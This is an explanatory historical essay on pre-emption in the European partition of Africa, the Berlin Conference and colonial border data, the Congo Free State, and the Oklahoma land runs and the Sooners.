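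The British consul, Edward Hewett, arrived on 19 July with instructions to make treaties of his own. The kings had been asking Britain for protection for several years. According to Hansard, a member of parliament had asked in March why Hewett was still in England when his district needed him, and a minister replied that he had been severely ill. The British government had worried mainly about the French. Hewett then collected treaties around the Niger delta, and Britain declared a protectorate there the next year.

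Cameroon was already useful to Germany and Britain, whose firms bought palm oil and ivory on the river. A German *Memorandum on the German Protectorates*, from 1885, describes the government's policy as extending state protection to places where Germans already traded. That fits the coast better than the hinterland, where the firms did not yet trade. It also leaves out the reason for the hurry. Bolt writes that Bismarck still doubted that colonies were useful but had begun to fear that Britain and France would claim the whole continent.

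### Bechuanaland, Uganda and Lord Rosebery

Germany's new colony in the south-west alarmed British officials at the Cape, because only the Kalahari and its edges separated it from the Transvaal, an independent republic of Dutch-speaking settlers. If the two joined, they could block the route north from the Cape. Britain sent an expedition and in 1885 declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland, now Botswana. The high commissioner, Sir Hercules Robinson, wrote that Britain had no interest in the country north of the Molopo River except as a road to the interior. He recommended keeping out freebooters and foreign powers while doing as little as possible to govern or settle it. His remarks suggest that Britain would have had no reason to take that land in 1885 if it had had no rivals.

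Uganda was a similar case, but more political. In 1888 the British government chartered a company to develop its sphere in East Africa. In 1890 King Mwanga of Buganda both accepted the company's protection and signed a treaty with the German agent Karl Peters. That July Germany gave up its claims there in an agreement that gave it the small North Sea island of Heligoland, as Wang (2005) recounts in *Proclaiming a Protectorate over Uganda*. Porters had to carry everything between Buganda and the coast, so the company lost money and planned to leave. Missionaries campaigned for annexation because they feared expulsion. Ministers who wanted Britain to stay were also thinking of the Nile, which flows from Lake Victoria to Egypt.

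Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, was pressing a divided cabinet to keep Uganda when he spoke at the Royal Colonial Institute in London on 1 March 1893. The Spectator reported that week that he said the world is not elastic, that "we have to think of the future", and that Britain was, in mining language, "pegging out claims" for it. *Imperial Federation*, a Press Association cable printed in New Zealand, gives the phrase as "pegging out claims for the future". The two reports agree closely enough to make the wording reliable. The common variant "for posterity" is the title of a speech Joseph Chamberlain made in the House of Commons later that month.

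Rosebery gave both of the usual reasons for claiming early. The first was that the world is not elastic, so its land will run out. In the cable's account, he also reminded his listeners that their race aimed to mould the world according to Anglo-Saxon ideas, which implies that it mattered who got the land. He joked that he had twenty frontier questions open at once, and that when officials sent him proper maps, the places in dispute were almost never on them. He was addressing people who already favoured the empire and wanted their support for a policy, so the speech may overstate how far ahead the government was looking, but it is still a foreign secretary's public defence of taking land for later use.

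The Spectator liked the phrase but pointed out that under Australian mining law a man who pegged out a claim had to work it or let somebody else take it. The Berlin conference of 1884–85 had applied much the same idea to new claims on the African coast in its rule of effective occupation.

Britain made Uganda a protectorate in 1894. The railway from the coast reached Lake Victoria in 1901.

### Fashoda

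Germany and Italy recognized Britain's claim to the upper Nile in treaties of the early 1890s, although Britain had no one there. France had not recognized the claim. In 1893 a French engineer, Victor Prompt, suggested that whoever built a dam on the upper Nile could flood Egypt or deprive it of water. In 1895 the British government declared that it would regard a French expedition to the area as an unfriendly act. France sent one the following year, hoping to force Britain to negotiate about Egypt.

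Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand spent two years crossing Africa from the Congo with a few French officers and about 120 African soldiers. He reached the abandoned fort of Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, on 10 July 1898. Meanwhile, Britain was reconquering the Sudan for Egypt. According to The Spectator, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had said in 1896 that Egypt would not be safe until its flag flew over Khartoum. General Herbert Kitchener defeated the Sudanese army near Khartoum on 2 September and arrived at Fashoda on 19 September with gunboats and a much larger force than Marchand's.

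Marchand had reached Fashoda ten weeks before Kitchener, but Kitchener had more soldiers. Britain and France prepared for war for several weeks. The French government then ordered Marchand to leave, and in March 1899 the two countries agreed on a boundary that kept France out of the Nile valley. Fashoda was surrounded by swamp and had no commercial value to either country, and probably no one could have built a dam there in the 1890s.

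### What African rulers were trying to do

Most African rulers wanted to trade with Europeans and keep their independence. When Britain offered its protection to Prempeh I of Asante, in today's Ghana, in 1891, he replied that his kingdom would never commit itself to such a policy but would remain friendly with all white men. The UNESCO history objects to calling rulers who sided with Europeans "collaborators", arguing that they made alliances to preserve their sovereignty or to regain what they had lost to an African neighbour.

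Before the Duala kings signed their 1884 treaty with Germany, they had the German consul sign a list of their conditions, according to AfricAvenir, an organisation that works on African history. One ruler, Lock Priso, refused to sign the treaty. It promised that existing property and customs would be respected and that the kings would keep receiving their tax on trade, as Afrolegends' *Colonial Treaties in Africa* (2017) summarises it. But the historian Robbie Aitken, in *Treaty of Protection with Chiefs of Cameroon Coast (1884)*, calls its terms deliberately ambiguous and thinks they hid the Germans' intention to take the territory and its trade routes. Thirty years later the Germans hanged King Bell's grandson, who had led the resistance to their seizure of Duala land.

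Other rulers used one European power to hold off another. The king and chiefs of Little Popo, on the Togo coast, asked the German emperor to protect them from annexation, in a petition that appears in Afrolegends' *German Colonial Treaties in Africa*. The elite of Buganda helped Britain subdue the neighbouring kingdoms and received a favoured position in return. The Tukulor empire, on the upper Niger, signed treaties with France to guard against attack and helped France against other states, but France attacked it a few years later. Such requests sped up the race. They gave European agents documents to take home and reasons to hurry, and a ruler who wanted German help against Britain had to get it before the British came.

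Armed resistance delayed European control of claimed territory. Samori Ture, who had built a large state in West Africa, fought the French until they captured him in 1898. Peoples without a central government were often the hardest to conquer, since nobody could surrender on behalf of the rest. Britain could not declare victory over the Igbo of southern Nigeria until 1910, and France needed twenty years to subdue the forest communities of Côte d'Ivoire.

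Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy whose Italian text made his country an Italian protectorate. The Amharic text only allowed him to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers. Britain accepted the Italian reading and drew boundaries with Italy on that basis. Menelik rejected it, and in 1891 he wrote to the European governments that he did not intend to stand by while distant powers divided Africa. He was also competing for territory himself. He set out his own claims in the same letter, and his armies were already conquering land to the south. He also bought modern rifles in large numbers. On 1 March 1896 roughly 100,000 Ethiopian soldiers destroyed an Italian army of about 17,000 at Adwa. The other European governments had recognised Italy's claim when doing so required nothing of them, but none would fight for it. Italy gave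 up its claim to Ethiopia, though it kept Eritrea on the coast.

### How much is left for pre-emption to explain

In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), the classic account of British policy, Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that ministers cared about Africa chiefly because it lay on the routes to India. British trade with tropical Africa was small, and officials preferred influence to annexation because it was cheaper. In their account, partition began after nationalist movements threatened British interests in Egypt and South Africa. Britain occupied Egypt, and France looked for compensation elsewhere. The theory fits the choices Britain made, since Salisbury conceded vast areas of West Africa to France but was ready to fight over marshland on the Nile.

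The theory that Britain's occupation of Egypt in 1882 set off the partition is weakest on timing, because Leopold, Portugal and France had all begun to expand before then. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner treat French moves on the West African coast in 1882–83 as the continuation of a policy already three years old. According to the UNESCO history, historians have tested the theory in several regions and found it inadequate. Even where it works best, it depends on pre-emption, since Britain had no use for Uganda or Fashoda except to prevent another power from threatening Egypt from there.

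In *Imperialism* (1902), Hobson blamed finance for colonial expansion. He argued that incomes in industrial countries were so unequal that the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home, while workers could not afford to buy what the factories made. Investors then pushed governments to secure outlets abroad. This argument fits Egypt's bondholders and the owners of South Africa's gold mines well. Elsewhere, as Bolt points out, European investment was marginal, and Portugal took huge territories when it had little industry or surplus capital. Hobson's supporters can answer that investors were thinking of future profits, but they must then explain why investors wanted the land so early. The most likely reason is that a rival might close it to them.

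The argument from trade has the best data. In 1973 the historian A. G. Hopkins proposed that falling palm oil prices after the 1860s set African producers, African rulers and European merchants against one another. Rulers raised tolls to protect their incomes, and merchants asked their governments to intervene. Frankema and colleagues tested the claim about prices with new trade records covering more than 50 products from 1808 to 1939. Palm oil did become cheaper relative to imports, as Hopkins said. But the relative prices of gum and groundnuts, the main exports from Senegal and the Gambia, kept rising until the mid-1880s. Across all exports, the price of West African goods relative to imports rose by about 1.9% a year from 1835 to 1885, more than doubling over the period.

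Their figures also help explain why France moved first in West Africa. The shares in the table are of all exports from each empire's colonies to the home country, excluding Britain's self-governing dominions such as Canada.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa's share of colonial exports, 1870s | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| West Africa's share, 1880s | 1.1% | 15.4% |
| Yearly growth in what West African exports could buy, 1853–85 | 4.65% | 4.96% |
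| Part of that growth due to better prices | 32% | 55% |

Frankema and colleagues argue that trade made the expense of the scramble easier to defend in Paris, but they do not think it was the only cause. They accept that nobody can formally test whether France would have invaded without the price boom. Rising revenue and falling costs would make even a sole claimant want to act sooner, but not as early as 1880. The railway that France began in the early 1880s reached the Niger only in 1904, and most of West Africa's other lines date from after 1890. Before the railways arrived, the interior could not export bulky crops at a profit, so a claimant without rivals would have lost little by waiting.

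The boom also ended just as the powers were dividing the land. Relative prices fell from the mid-1880s, and by 1939 they had lost all their gains since the early 1800s. Exports still grew because railways opened up new areas, but their purchasing power rose by only 2% a year in French West Africa between 1885 and 1929, compared with 5.5% in the British colonies. The race also damaged the trade that France was competing for, as exports from the French territories dropped sharply during the conquest. Frankema and colleagues connect this drop to the French military campaigns, which disrupted trade far more than the British ones.

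In a 1969 book, the historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler argued that Bismarck took up colonies for domestic reasons, to steady a depressed German economy and to rally voters behind a conservative order that the socialist movement threatened. This explains a good deal that diplomacy does not, including why Bismarck acted a few months before the election of October 1884 and lost interest in colonies soon afterwards. But colonies could only win votes in 1884 if the public wanted them then, and it wanted them partly out of *Torschlusspanik*, the panic of people who see a gate closing. Domestic politics can explain why Bismarck gave in to this panic, which came from watching Britain and France.

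Pre-emption therefore explains some parts of the partition much better than others. It explains little about Egypt, where Britain had plenty to protect, and only partly explains the first French and Belgian moves, which owed more to exaggerated hopes. It is most convincing for the claims that followed. For decades British and German merchants had traded on African coasts without their governments having to rule there. They could no longer rely on this once France began annexing territory and charging higher duties on foreign goods. Britain then claimed Bechuanaland and Uganda years before it had any economic use for them, and its officials named the rivals they were trying to keep out.

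### Bargains between rivals

The European governments settled their competing claims by agreeing on boundaries and never went to war with one another over the partition, though Britain fought the two Boer republics from 1899 to 1902. Britain and Germany divided East Africa in 1886 and revised the division in 1890. France and Germany each settled boundaries with Portugal in 1886. Britain and France agreed on a line from the Niger to Lake Chad in 1890. Much of the land France received was in the Sahara, and Salisbury told the House of Lords that farmers would call it "very light" land. Britain and France completed their division of West Africa in 1898.

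These agreements spared Europeans a great deal of fighting but made things worse for Africans, who found it harder to play governments off against each other once those governments had settled their differences. In 1890 the governments also agreed not to sell arms to Africans, and most of the armies they later attacked had old guns or none.

Governments still had reason to claim land early despite these bargains. Germany exchanged a claim to Uganda, where it governed nobody, for an island it could fortify. A government could therefore gain from claiming land it never meant to use, as long as a rival wanted it. Other powers could also ignore a deal between two governments, as France did on the Nile. Even the prospect of a general settlement could speed up the scramble. The UNESCO history reports that it became more intense when the powers learned in 1884 that they would meet in Berlin to discuss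 the Congo.

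## Treaty text and border data: what the Berlin Conference changed

From 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, diplomats from fourteen states met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new claims in Africa. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists the main European claimants, along with the United States, the Ottoman Empire and countries such as Denmark and Russia that had no African colonies. The diplomats wrote general rules for claiming land while the race for it was under way. Contrary to a common belief, they did not divide the continent among themselves on a map. The dates of later claims give some idea of what difference the rules made.

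### Why they met

Bismarck and the French prime minister, Jules Ferry, arranged the conference between April and October 1884. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, traces the conference to their shared wish to limit British influence. France resented the British position in Egypt, and Germany thought Britain was obstructing it in Cameroon, south-west Africa and the Pacific. Both also had reason to distrust private deals between two governments, because Britain's abandoned treaty with Portugal would have closed the mouth of the Congo to other countries' traders. Leopold's association was a private body that claimed sovereignty over part of the Congo basin, and the United States had already recognised its flag.

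Bismarck and Ferry put three subjects on the agenda: free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities that would make a new occupation on the African coast count as effective.

No African government took part in the conference. The organisers did not even invite the sultan of Zanzibar, although the major European states recognised his full sovereignty at the time. A week before the diplomats signed the treaty, the Lagos Observer newspaper complained that perhaps nobody had ever seen "a robbery on so large a scale" (African Arguments, *A robbery on so large a scale*, 2024).

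### What the General Act required

The opening articles of the 38-article *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* created a free-trade zone covering the Congo basin and a belt of land from there to the Indian Ocean. Ships of every nation could trade in it on equal terms. Governments there could not grant monopolies or charge import duties, though the powers could reconsider the ban on duties after twenty years. These governments could tax goods only to pay for spending in the interests of trade.

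Craven argues that these terms could have discouraged colonisation without forbidding it. A government that could neither tax imports nor favour its own merchants would struggle to pay for a colony in the zone and gain little from it. In the earlier settling example, a rule that halved the rent an owner could collect would delay identical racers from year 23.1 to year 46.2. They would still settle too early, because the best date would also become about 23 years later, but everyone would have longer to negotiate.

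The Act also called for an international commission to supervise the trade rules in parts of the zone that no power ruled. It would start work once five signatories had appointed delegates. This was the closest the Act came to keeping land open to everyone's trade without a colonial government, but the powers never set the commission up.

Articles 34 and 35 dealt with new claims. Article 34 required a power that took possession of a stretch of African coast, or assumed a protectorate over one, to notify the other signatories so that they could make any claims of their own. Article 35 required the powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade. This obligation is the Act's version of effective occupation, the requirement that a claimant exercise real authority over a territory for the claim to count.

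Both articles applied only to new claims on the coast, where little land was still unclaimed, and not to the interior, where most of the land was. Article 35 also set no deadline for establishing authority, named nobody to judge whether a power had established enough, and did not make a power forfeit the land if it fell short.

A government declaring a protectorate had only to notify the other powers. Other governments had wanted a stricter rule because British treaties of protection seemed to give Britain little more than jurisdiction over its own subjects, but British diplomats kept protectorates out of Article 35. Lord Granville explained that annexation took over a territory's sovereignty, while a protectorate recognised the inhabitants' right to their own country. His officials were less sure. Just before the conference, Percy Anderson of the Foreign Office asked in a memorandum how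 Britain interpreted the treaties that Hewett was collecting around the Niger delta, since the Germans interpreted very similar treaties as giving them an exclusive protectorate.

The diplomats also left open whether the inhabitants had to agree. John Kasson, an American delegate, proposed that a valid occupation should require their voluntary consent unless they had provoked the aggression, but the Act contains no such condition. Lawyers argued for years about whether consent was necessary. A state claiming land by occupation assumed that nobody was sovereign over it, whereas a state signing a treaty of protection assumed that the local ruler had the authority to sign. The English jurist John Westlake held that treaties with peoples he called uncivilised could not create a title by themselves, because those peoples had no sovereignty to transfer. Others, including the Belgian lawyer Ernest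 Nys, thought that a valid title required a treaty made with free and informed consent.

The Act therefore set rules for claiming land but did not prohibit claims, unlike the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans national appropriation in outer space.

### Whether the conference divided Africa

Scholars as well as journalists have repeated the story that the Berlin Conference drew Africa's colonial borders. The appendix to *Endogenous Colonial Borders* quotes an encyclopedia of Africa, several newspaper-style histories and a 2019 book by two political scientists, who wrote that the conference "set the colonial boundaries".

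Historians have long rejected the idea that the Berlin Conference divided Africa. Sybil Crowe, in her 1942 history of the conference, thought its importance in international law had been grossly exaggerated. She pointed out that nearly all the coasts it covered had already been claimed, and that powers had to give notice only after taking land. The free trade it promised on the Congo and the Niger gave way to monopolies. In 1996 Simon Katzenellenbogen summed up historians' view of the borders in the title "It Didn't Happen at Berlin". He wrote that, apart from creating the Congo Free State, the conference "did not really accomplish much" (quoted in Broadstreet's *African Borders*).

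The best evidence on what the conference changed comes from Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2025), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*. They recorded when European governments first agreed on each of the 107 borders between African colonies, and when those governments last made a major change to it. The median year was 1891 for the first agreement and 1908 for the last major change. They also used historical maps to measure how much land Europeans formally claimed in three different years.

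| | 1887 | 1895 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land claimed more than 300 km from the coast | 22% | 58% | 90% |
| Borders agreed in some form | 31% | 55% | 70% |
| Borders in their final form | 7% | 25% | 36% |

Two years after the conference, only 22% of the interior had been claimed, or 14% without the Congo Free State. The Congo is the one place where the story that the conference drew Africa's borders is partly true. France and Portugal agreed frontiers with Leopold's association during the conference, though outside its official sessions. Even there, governments later replaced many of the original straight lines with rivers and lakes.

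Craven accepts that Crowe was right about the text but thinks she took too narrow a view of its effects. He discusses the legal scholar Antony Anghie, who argues that the conference gave colonial rule a legal justification by treating Africa as if it belonged to nobody. A text can do that without changing any borders. It is much harder to show that any government that took land after 1885 would have held back without this justification, and Gallieni's 1881 report from the Niger suggests that French officers had not been waiting for one.

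### What notice and occupation do to a race

A duty to give notice can prevent accidental clashes like the one Hewett and Nachtigal risked on the Cameroon River. If a government learns promptly that a rival has taken a place, it can cancel its own expedition or object before both sides have soldiers there. But under Article 34 the notice came with the claim or after it, so whoever got there first still had the advantage. The other powers also learned from each notice that less coast was left.

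An occupation test rewards early expeditions, because a claimant who waits to govern the land may lose it to someone who does not wait. A strict test delays the first claim but brings forward the first use. In the settling example, if everyone honours paper claims, somebody can file today and leave the land empty until the best date to settle it. If only settlement counts, nobody claims the land until year 23.1, when the winner settles it, 30 years before the best date.

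The choice between the two rules depends on whether avoiding waste matters more than having time to decide who ought to have the land. The paper claim is better for avoiding waste, while the strict test allows that time by leaving ownership open for 23 years.

The partition of Africa was much closer to the paper claim. Paine and colleagues report that treaties with African rulers became the accepted proof of a claim, although they rarely meant that anyone was administering the place. British agents averaged fewer than one such treaty a year from 1808 to 1883, and 59 a year from 1884 to 1893. A treaty with a powerful ruler was especially valuable because the colonial powers agreed that it covered everyone under that ruler's authority. For example, France signed a treaty in 1881 with Futa Jalon, in what is now Guinea, and Portugal later recognised a French protectorate there, although France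 did not defeat Futa Jalon until 1896.

### Faster, slower or simply on record

The jump in British treaties began too early to be an effect of the new rules. The ten-year average starts in 1884, and Hewett was already collecting treaties that summer, before Bismarck and Ferry had settled the agenda. The Act came into force only on 19 April 1886, according to UK Parliament's *General Act of the Conference at Berlin*.

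The rules covered the coast but not the interior, so if they sped up claiming, the coast should have filled up faster. Whether it did depends on the measure. Between 1887 and 1895, the claimed share of land within 300 kilometres of the sea rose by 27 percentage points, from 56% to 83%, while the share farther inland rose by 36 points. But there was less coast left to take, and Europeans claimed 61% of what remained there, compared with 46% of what remained inland. The comparison is rough because the coast was also easier to reach, and the 300-kilometre band includes a good deal of land that the Act did not cover.

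There is better evidence that the prospect of the conference sped up territorial claims. Craven writes that powers extended their claims to strengthen their positions before the bargaining. While the diplomats met in Berlin, Karl Peters was collecting treaties in East Africa for a German colonial society, and the German emperor granted the society a charter the day after the conference closed. The German annexations of July 1884 are weaker examples, since Bismarck already had other reasons to hurry.

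Governments divided most of the interior on paper through bilateral agreements from 1889 to 1894, which the Act had not required. Some tried to extend their coastal claims inland by arguing that whoever held a coast had a right to the land behind it. French diplomats rejected this argument in 1898, when accepting it would have meant losing a town on the Niger. They said that the coast was curved, so every point inland lay behind several stretches of it.

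The dates give no sign that the rules slowed the scramble. They are most consistent with the meeting speeding it up a little and the rules then recording it. A stricter rule might have had more effect, but the governments writing the rules were also competing for territory, and Britain used its influence to weaken the test it expected to fail.

### How governments chose the borders

Claiming land through treaties gave Europeans a reason to learn where each ruler's territory ended. In 1890 Britain and France agreed that Britain should have whatever "fairly belongs" to the Sokoto Caliphate. Neither knew how far north the caliphate reached, so they drew a straight line from the Niger to Lake Chad. French officers then found that several states north of Sokoto had never been part of it. The two governments moved the line in 1898 and again in 1904, when they agreed that France should, as far as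 possible, have two of those states, Maradi and Zinder.

Paine and colleagues tested whether this was typical. For each of the 107 borders, they read treaties and diplomatic histories and judged whether Europeans had deliberately placed it along a known political frontier. They concluded that Europeans had done so for 66 borders, or 62%. In 47 cases, the border followed the frontier of an African state. Others followed the edges of white settlements or Ottoman territory.

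They also divided the continent into 10,341 squares about 55 kilometres across and mapped 46 states that had existed before colonial rule. After allowing for geography and other differences, they estimated the chance that a square contained a modern border:

| Type of square | With this feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| On the frontier of an African state | 23.8% | 14.2% |
| Wholly inside an African state | 6.6% | 16.0% |

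Large rivers and lakes were even more strongly associated with borders, though this comparison does not adjust for other differences. The chance of a border rose from 14.4% to 50% where one of the ten largest lakes was present. Straight lines were the main feature of only 37% of borders, and most of those were in deserts.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that Europeans drew the borders at random. The 62% is less certain than the figures from the squares, because it depends on the researchers' judgement about what influenced each decision, and because the old frontiers were often zones several miles wide. The figures can't show what Berlin changed, because nobody can observe how Africa would have been divided without the conference. They also don't show that the borders were good for the people inside them. Paine and colleagues think much of the harm came from forcing peoples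 with no shared political history into one large colony, which would have happened wherever the borders were drawn.

### Later conflict among divided peoples

Independent African governments kept most of the colonial borders, so the claims of the 1880s and 1890s still affect people who had no part in them. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, studied what happened to peoples whose land the borders divided. They used a 1959 map by the anthropologist George Murdock of where 825 ethnic groups lived around the time of colonisation. They counted a group as divided if at least a tenth of its homeland lay in a different country from the rest. This gave them 229 divided groups to compare with 596 others.

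Political violence was more common, deadlier and longer-lasting in the divided homelands. Neighbouring countries sent in their armies more often, and governments discriminated more against the divided groups. The 2013 version of *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* used records of more than 43,000 conflict events between 1997 and 2010. Its most cautious estimate was that conflict was about 30% more intense where divided groups lived.

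Treating the border as the cause assumes that divided and undivided groups were otherwise alike. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found that they were, apart from the size of their homelands and the presence of water. Paine and colleagues doubt it. On their map, borders seldom cut through the middle of a precolonial African state, so divided peoples more often lacked a central government. That difference could itself have affected how much fighting occurred a century later.

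Murdock's data do not show the difference. By his classification, borders divided 27% of the groups that had states and 29% of the rest. Paine and colleagues attribute this to errors in his data. They checked all 32 groups that he classed as states and that counted as divided, and agreed with both labels for only two. This makes the comparison less like an experiment than it first appeared, but it does not show that the finding about violence is wrong, and Paine and colleagues do not claim that it is.

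The reason for the violence is also uncertain. Houle and Conroy-Krutz argue that division weakened people's attachment to their ethnic group. If so, foreign armies and hostile governments may explain more of the fighting than loyalty to relatives across the border does. Europeans colonised nearly all the groups, divided or not, so comparing them measures only the extra harm of being divided, which is a small part of what the scramble did.

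### The Congo Free State

Leopold's association gained more from the conference than anyone else. Germany recognised it a week before the conference opened, Britain recognised it a month after the opening, and most of the other participants followed by the end of February. The association then joined the General Act, and in July 1885 it became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its king.

None of the larger powers trusted Leopold much, and one British official called his association "neither fish, flesh, nor red herring". But the association promised free trade, and a weak owner with no great power behind it alarmed them less than a strong rival. Leopold had also appeared to give France an option on the association's possessions in an 1884 agreement, so Britain and Germany had reason to hope that the association would survive. The arrangement succeeded as a settlement among the claimants,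 because they did not fight over the Congo.

Article 6 of the Act bound the governing powers to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" and improve their moral and material well-being, but it provided no inspectors and no penalty. The commission meant to oversee the unclaimed parts of the zone did not exist. Nobody had asked the inhabitants whether they wanted Leopold as their ruler.

The Free State was soon short of money, since it could not tax imports. Belgium lent it 25 million francs in 1890, and that year the powers allowed Leopold to charge import duties of 10%. This was still not enough, and in September 1891 he declared all "vacant" land to be state property, along with its ivory and rubber. A trader who bought rubber from Africans could now be charged with possessing stolen goods. The state also required Africans to work for hours every week as porters, paddlers or rubber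 gatherers, and its agents enforced this brutally. Estimates of the number who died run into the millions, but they are very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

Craven thinks the free-trade rules helped to cause this. In his view, they cut off ordinary revenue, which encouraged harsher ways of extracting wealth and led to the monopolies that the Act had banned. This is persuasive for 1891, when the state was close to ruin. It explains the following years less well, because the forced collection of rubber continued after rubber had made the Congo profitable. By then the main problem was that nobody could stop Leopold. Still, the case shows a risk in trying to prevent a race by making ownership unprofitable, since the owner may look for income that the rule-makers did not foresee.

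The agreement among the powers also made outside help less likely. African rulers elsewhere could sometimes seek one European government's help against another, but the powers had already accepted Leopold's title to the Congo, and challenging it would have reopened the question of who should have the territory. Some lawyers also defended him. Nys argued that the Free State had received its sovereignty from the African rulers who signed treaties with Stanley, not from the powers at Berlin, so the powers had no right to change its obligations later. On this argument, the African rulers' supposed consent protected Leopold from the only governments strong enough to restrain him.

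Pressure from outside took more than a decade to have an effect. In 1904 the British government published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, on the abuses, and Leopold's own government then appointed a commission of inquiry. The Foreign Office compiled a 265-page brief accusing Leopold of violating the spirit of the Berlin Act. In 1908 Belgium took over the Congo and agreed to pay him substantial sums.

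## Land records: the Oklahoma land runs and the lottery of 1901

The United States controlled Oklahoma in 1889 and had no foreign rival for it, so the government could decide when to open the land to settlers and how to distribute it. It first held five land runs, in which people raced from a start line to claim farms. In 1901 it gave farms away by lottery, and in 1906 it sold some land by sealed bid. Economists have used its records of who received each farm to study how the races and the lottery worked.

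### How the government got the land

After Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, the United States moved the Creek, Seminole, Cherokee and other nations from the Southeast to what became Indian Territory, often by force. Some of these nations sided with the Confederacy in the Civil War, and in 1866 the government used new treaties to take more of their land. It set aside about two million acres in the middle of the territory for other Native nations it planned to move there. Much of this tract stayed empty, and people called it the Unassigned Lands, as Maguire and Wiederholt (2018) explain in *1889 Oklahoma Land Run*.

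Surveyors divided the tract into square-mile sections and 160-acre quarters in the early 1870s, and in 1886–87 two companies built a railway across it, according to Chapman (1957). By then would-be settlers known as boomers had been demanding the land for years. Their best-known leader, David Payne, repeatedly led groups there, and soldiers usually removed them. On 1 March 1889 Congress ratified an agreement in which the Creek gave up their remaining rights. Three weeks later the president announced that the land would open at noon on 22 April.

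The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the government divide a reservation into individual farms for its residents and declare the rest "surplus". The government held runs into the Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi and Shawnee lands on 22 September 1891, the Cheyenne and Arapaho lands on 19 April 1892, and the Kickapoo lands on 23 May 1895.

The largest run, on 16 September 1893, was into the Cherokee Outlet, a strip along the Kansas border. The Cherokee had leased it to ranchers until the government ordered the ranchers out. The government then bought 8.1 million acres for $8.5 million, according to the Public Lands Foundation's *Oklahoma Land Rush* (2023). That is about $1.05 an acre, below the government's minimum price for public land at the time, $1.25.

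### The start line and the Sooners

In a run, everyone had to stay outside the boundary until noon on opening day. In his 1889 proclamation, the president warned that anyone who entered and occupied the land earlier would never gain a right to any of it. A farm went to the first qualified person who reached it and registered it at a land office. The homesteader received title, in a document called a patent, only after living on the land for the five years that the Homestead Act required.

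Some people, known as Sooners, entered early anyway and hid in the grass until they could pretend to have just arrived. People at the time claimed that Sooners took as many as half of the farms in 1889, which was probably an exaggeration. Some railway workers and deputy marshals, who were lawfully inside the boundary, also tried to claim farms.

The U.S. Supreme Court read the law as barring anyone inside the territory at noon from claiming a farm, whatever their reason for being there. In *Smith v. Townsend* (1893), it held that a railway employee could not claim the tract where he had been living. In 1898 it ruled against Ransom Payne, a deputy marshal who was inside at noon because his superior had sent him there.

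Those rulings left open what should happen to people who had scouted the land while it was closed but were back outside by noon, a question the Court took up in *Potter v. Hall* (1903). In *Hodges v. Colcord* (1904), it was still considering a dispute over a farm that an alleged Sooner had registered on 25 April 1889.

*What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush*, an article from the History channel, reports that settlers claimed more than 11,000 farms on the first day and that about 5,000 claims were in dispute by 1892. A rival could win a farm by proving that its holder was a Sooner, so people who had lost the race had good reason to accuse the winners. The threat of later losing the land made cheating less profitable, but the lawsuits used up part of the land's value.

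### The registration booths of 1893

Before the 1893 run, the government tried to stop Sooners by making everyone register. It put up nine booths in tents along the boundary and opened them on 11 September, five days before the race. Brown (1993) writes in *Building a Life* that more than 100,000 people came. The booths had far too few clerks, and in several places people waited in lines more than a mile long, in extreme heat during a drought. Dozens fainted, and a few elderly people reportedly died. Some people offered soldiers cash or liquor for a place near the front, and others sold their places. Hoke Smith, the secretary of the interior, then ordered more clerks and booths.

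A certificate from a booth gave its holder only the right to race, so people had to queue to register and then still race for land. Sooners still got into the Outlet. Smith had more success against the owners of land just outside the boundary, who had hoped to charge people to camp there. He let racers camp free on a strip 100 feet wide just inside the Outlet.

Racers who reached a plot had to show that they had got there first. They dug wells, ploughed a few furrows or started building shacks, and looked for neighbours who would vouch for them. According to Brown, most successful racers stayed only a few days before going home for supplies or to fetch their families, leaving their plots empty for weeks or months. A few furrows could be enough to hold 160 acres on the first day, though the law eventually required five years of residence.

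Town lots were harder to hold. In Perry, a thief reportedly pitched a tent over a man asleep on his own lot, woke him and asked what he was doing there. The man apologized and left, and didn't realize what had happened until two days later.

### How many people raced

Maguire and Wiederholt say that estimates for the first run vary, but that 50,000 people is the generally accepted figure. That would have been about four people for every farm. For the 1893 run, Moser, who writes for the Cherokee Nation in *The Cost of Free Land*, gives more than 100,000 people and 42,000 farms.

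Allen and Leonard challenged such numbers in 2020, using land patents, the federal farm census and an 1890 census of Oklahoma Territory. They concluded that historians had greatly overstated the crowds. A good deal of land went unclaimed for years, but none should have been left after the first day if there had been four people for every farm, all willing to take any farm they could get. People also bought little of the available land for cash, which they might have done if they had missed out on a free farm.

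The 1890 census counted 54,234 people in the Unassigned Lands. Maguire and Wiederholt found 6,872 people in 1,782 households in Payne County, just under four people per household. If the other counties were similar, the whole area had about 14,000 households, including those in towns and those that arrived after the run. If 50,000 people had each sought a farm for a separate household, some 36,000 must have left within about a year.

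Many did leave. The Clinton Evening News printed a story called "Going back home" four days after the run. Land patents record only the people who eventually got a farm, so they cannot show how many others came, found the good land taken and went home. Leftover land is strong evidence that land in general was not scarce, but weaker evidence about how many people wanted the best farms.

Allen and Leonard have a good explanation for the high figures. The newspapers they searched almost always described Guthrie, Oklahoma City or another new town, where people were competing for small lots near the railway. On the first day, 38 companies tried to found towns at Guthrie. A reporter there would have seen a huge crowd and could easily have assumed that the countryside was just as crowded.

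Demand for land in the Outlet was uneven. Brown writes that most racers headed for the eastern third, where the soil and rainfall were better, and several people often claimed the same farm. By 1894 settlers had claimed almost every farm in the five eastern counties, but farther west they had claimed only 60% of the available land in Woods County and 6% in Woodward County. In the Cheyenne and Arapaho opening of 1892, according to one history, only 25,000 people took part, and they passed over nearly two million acres.

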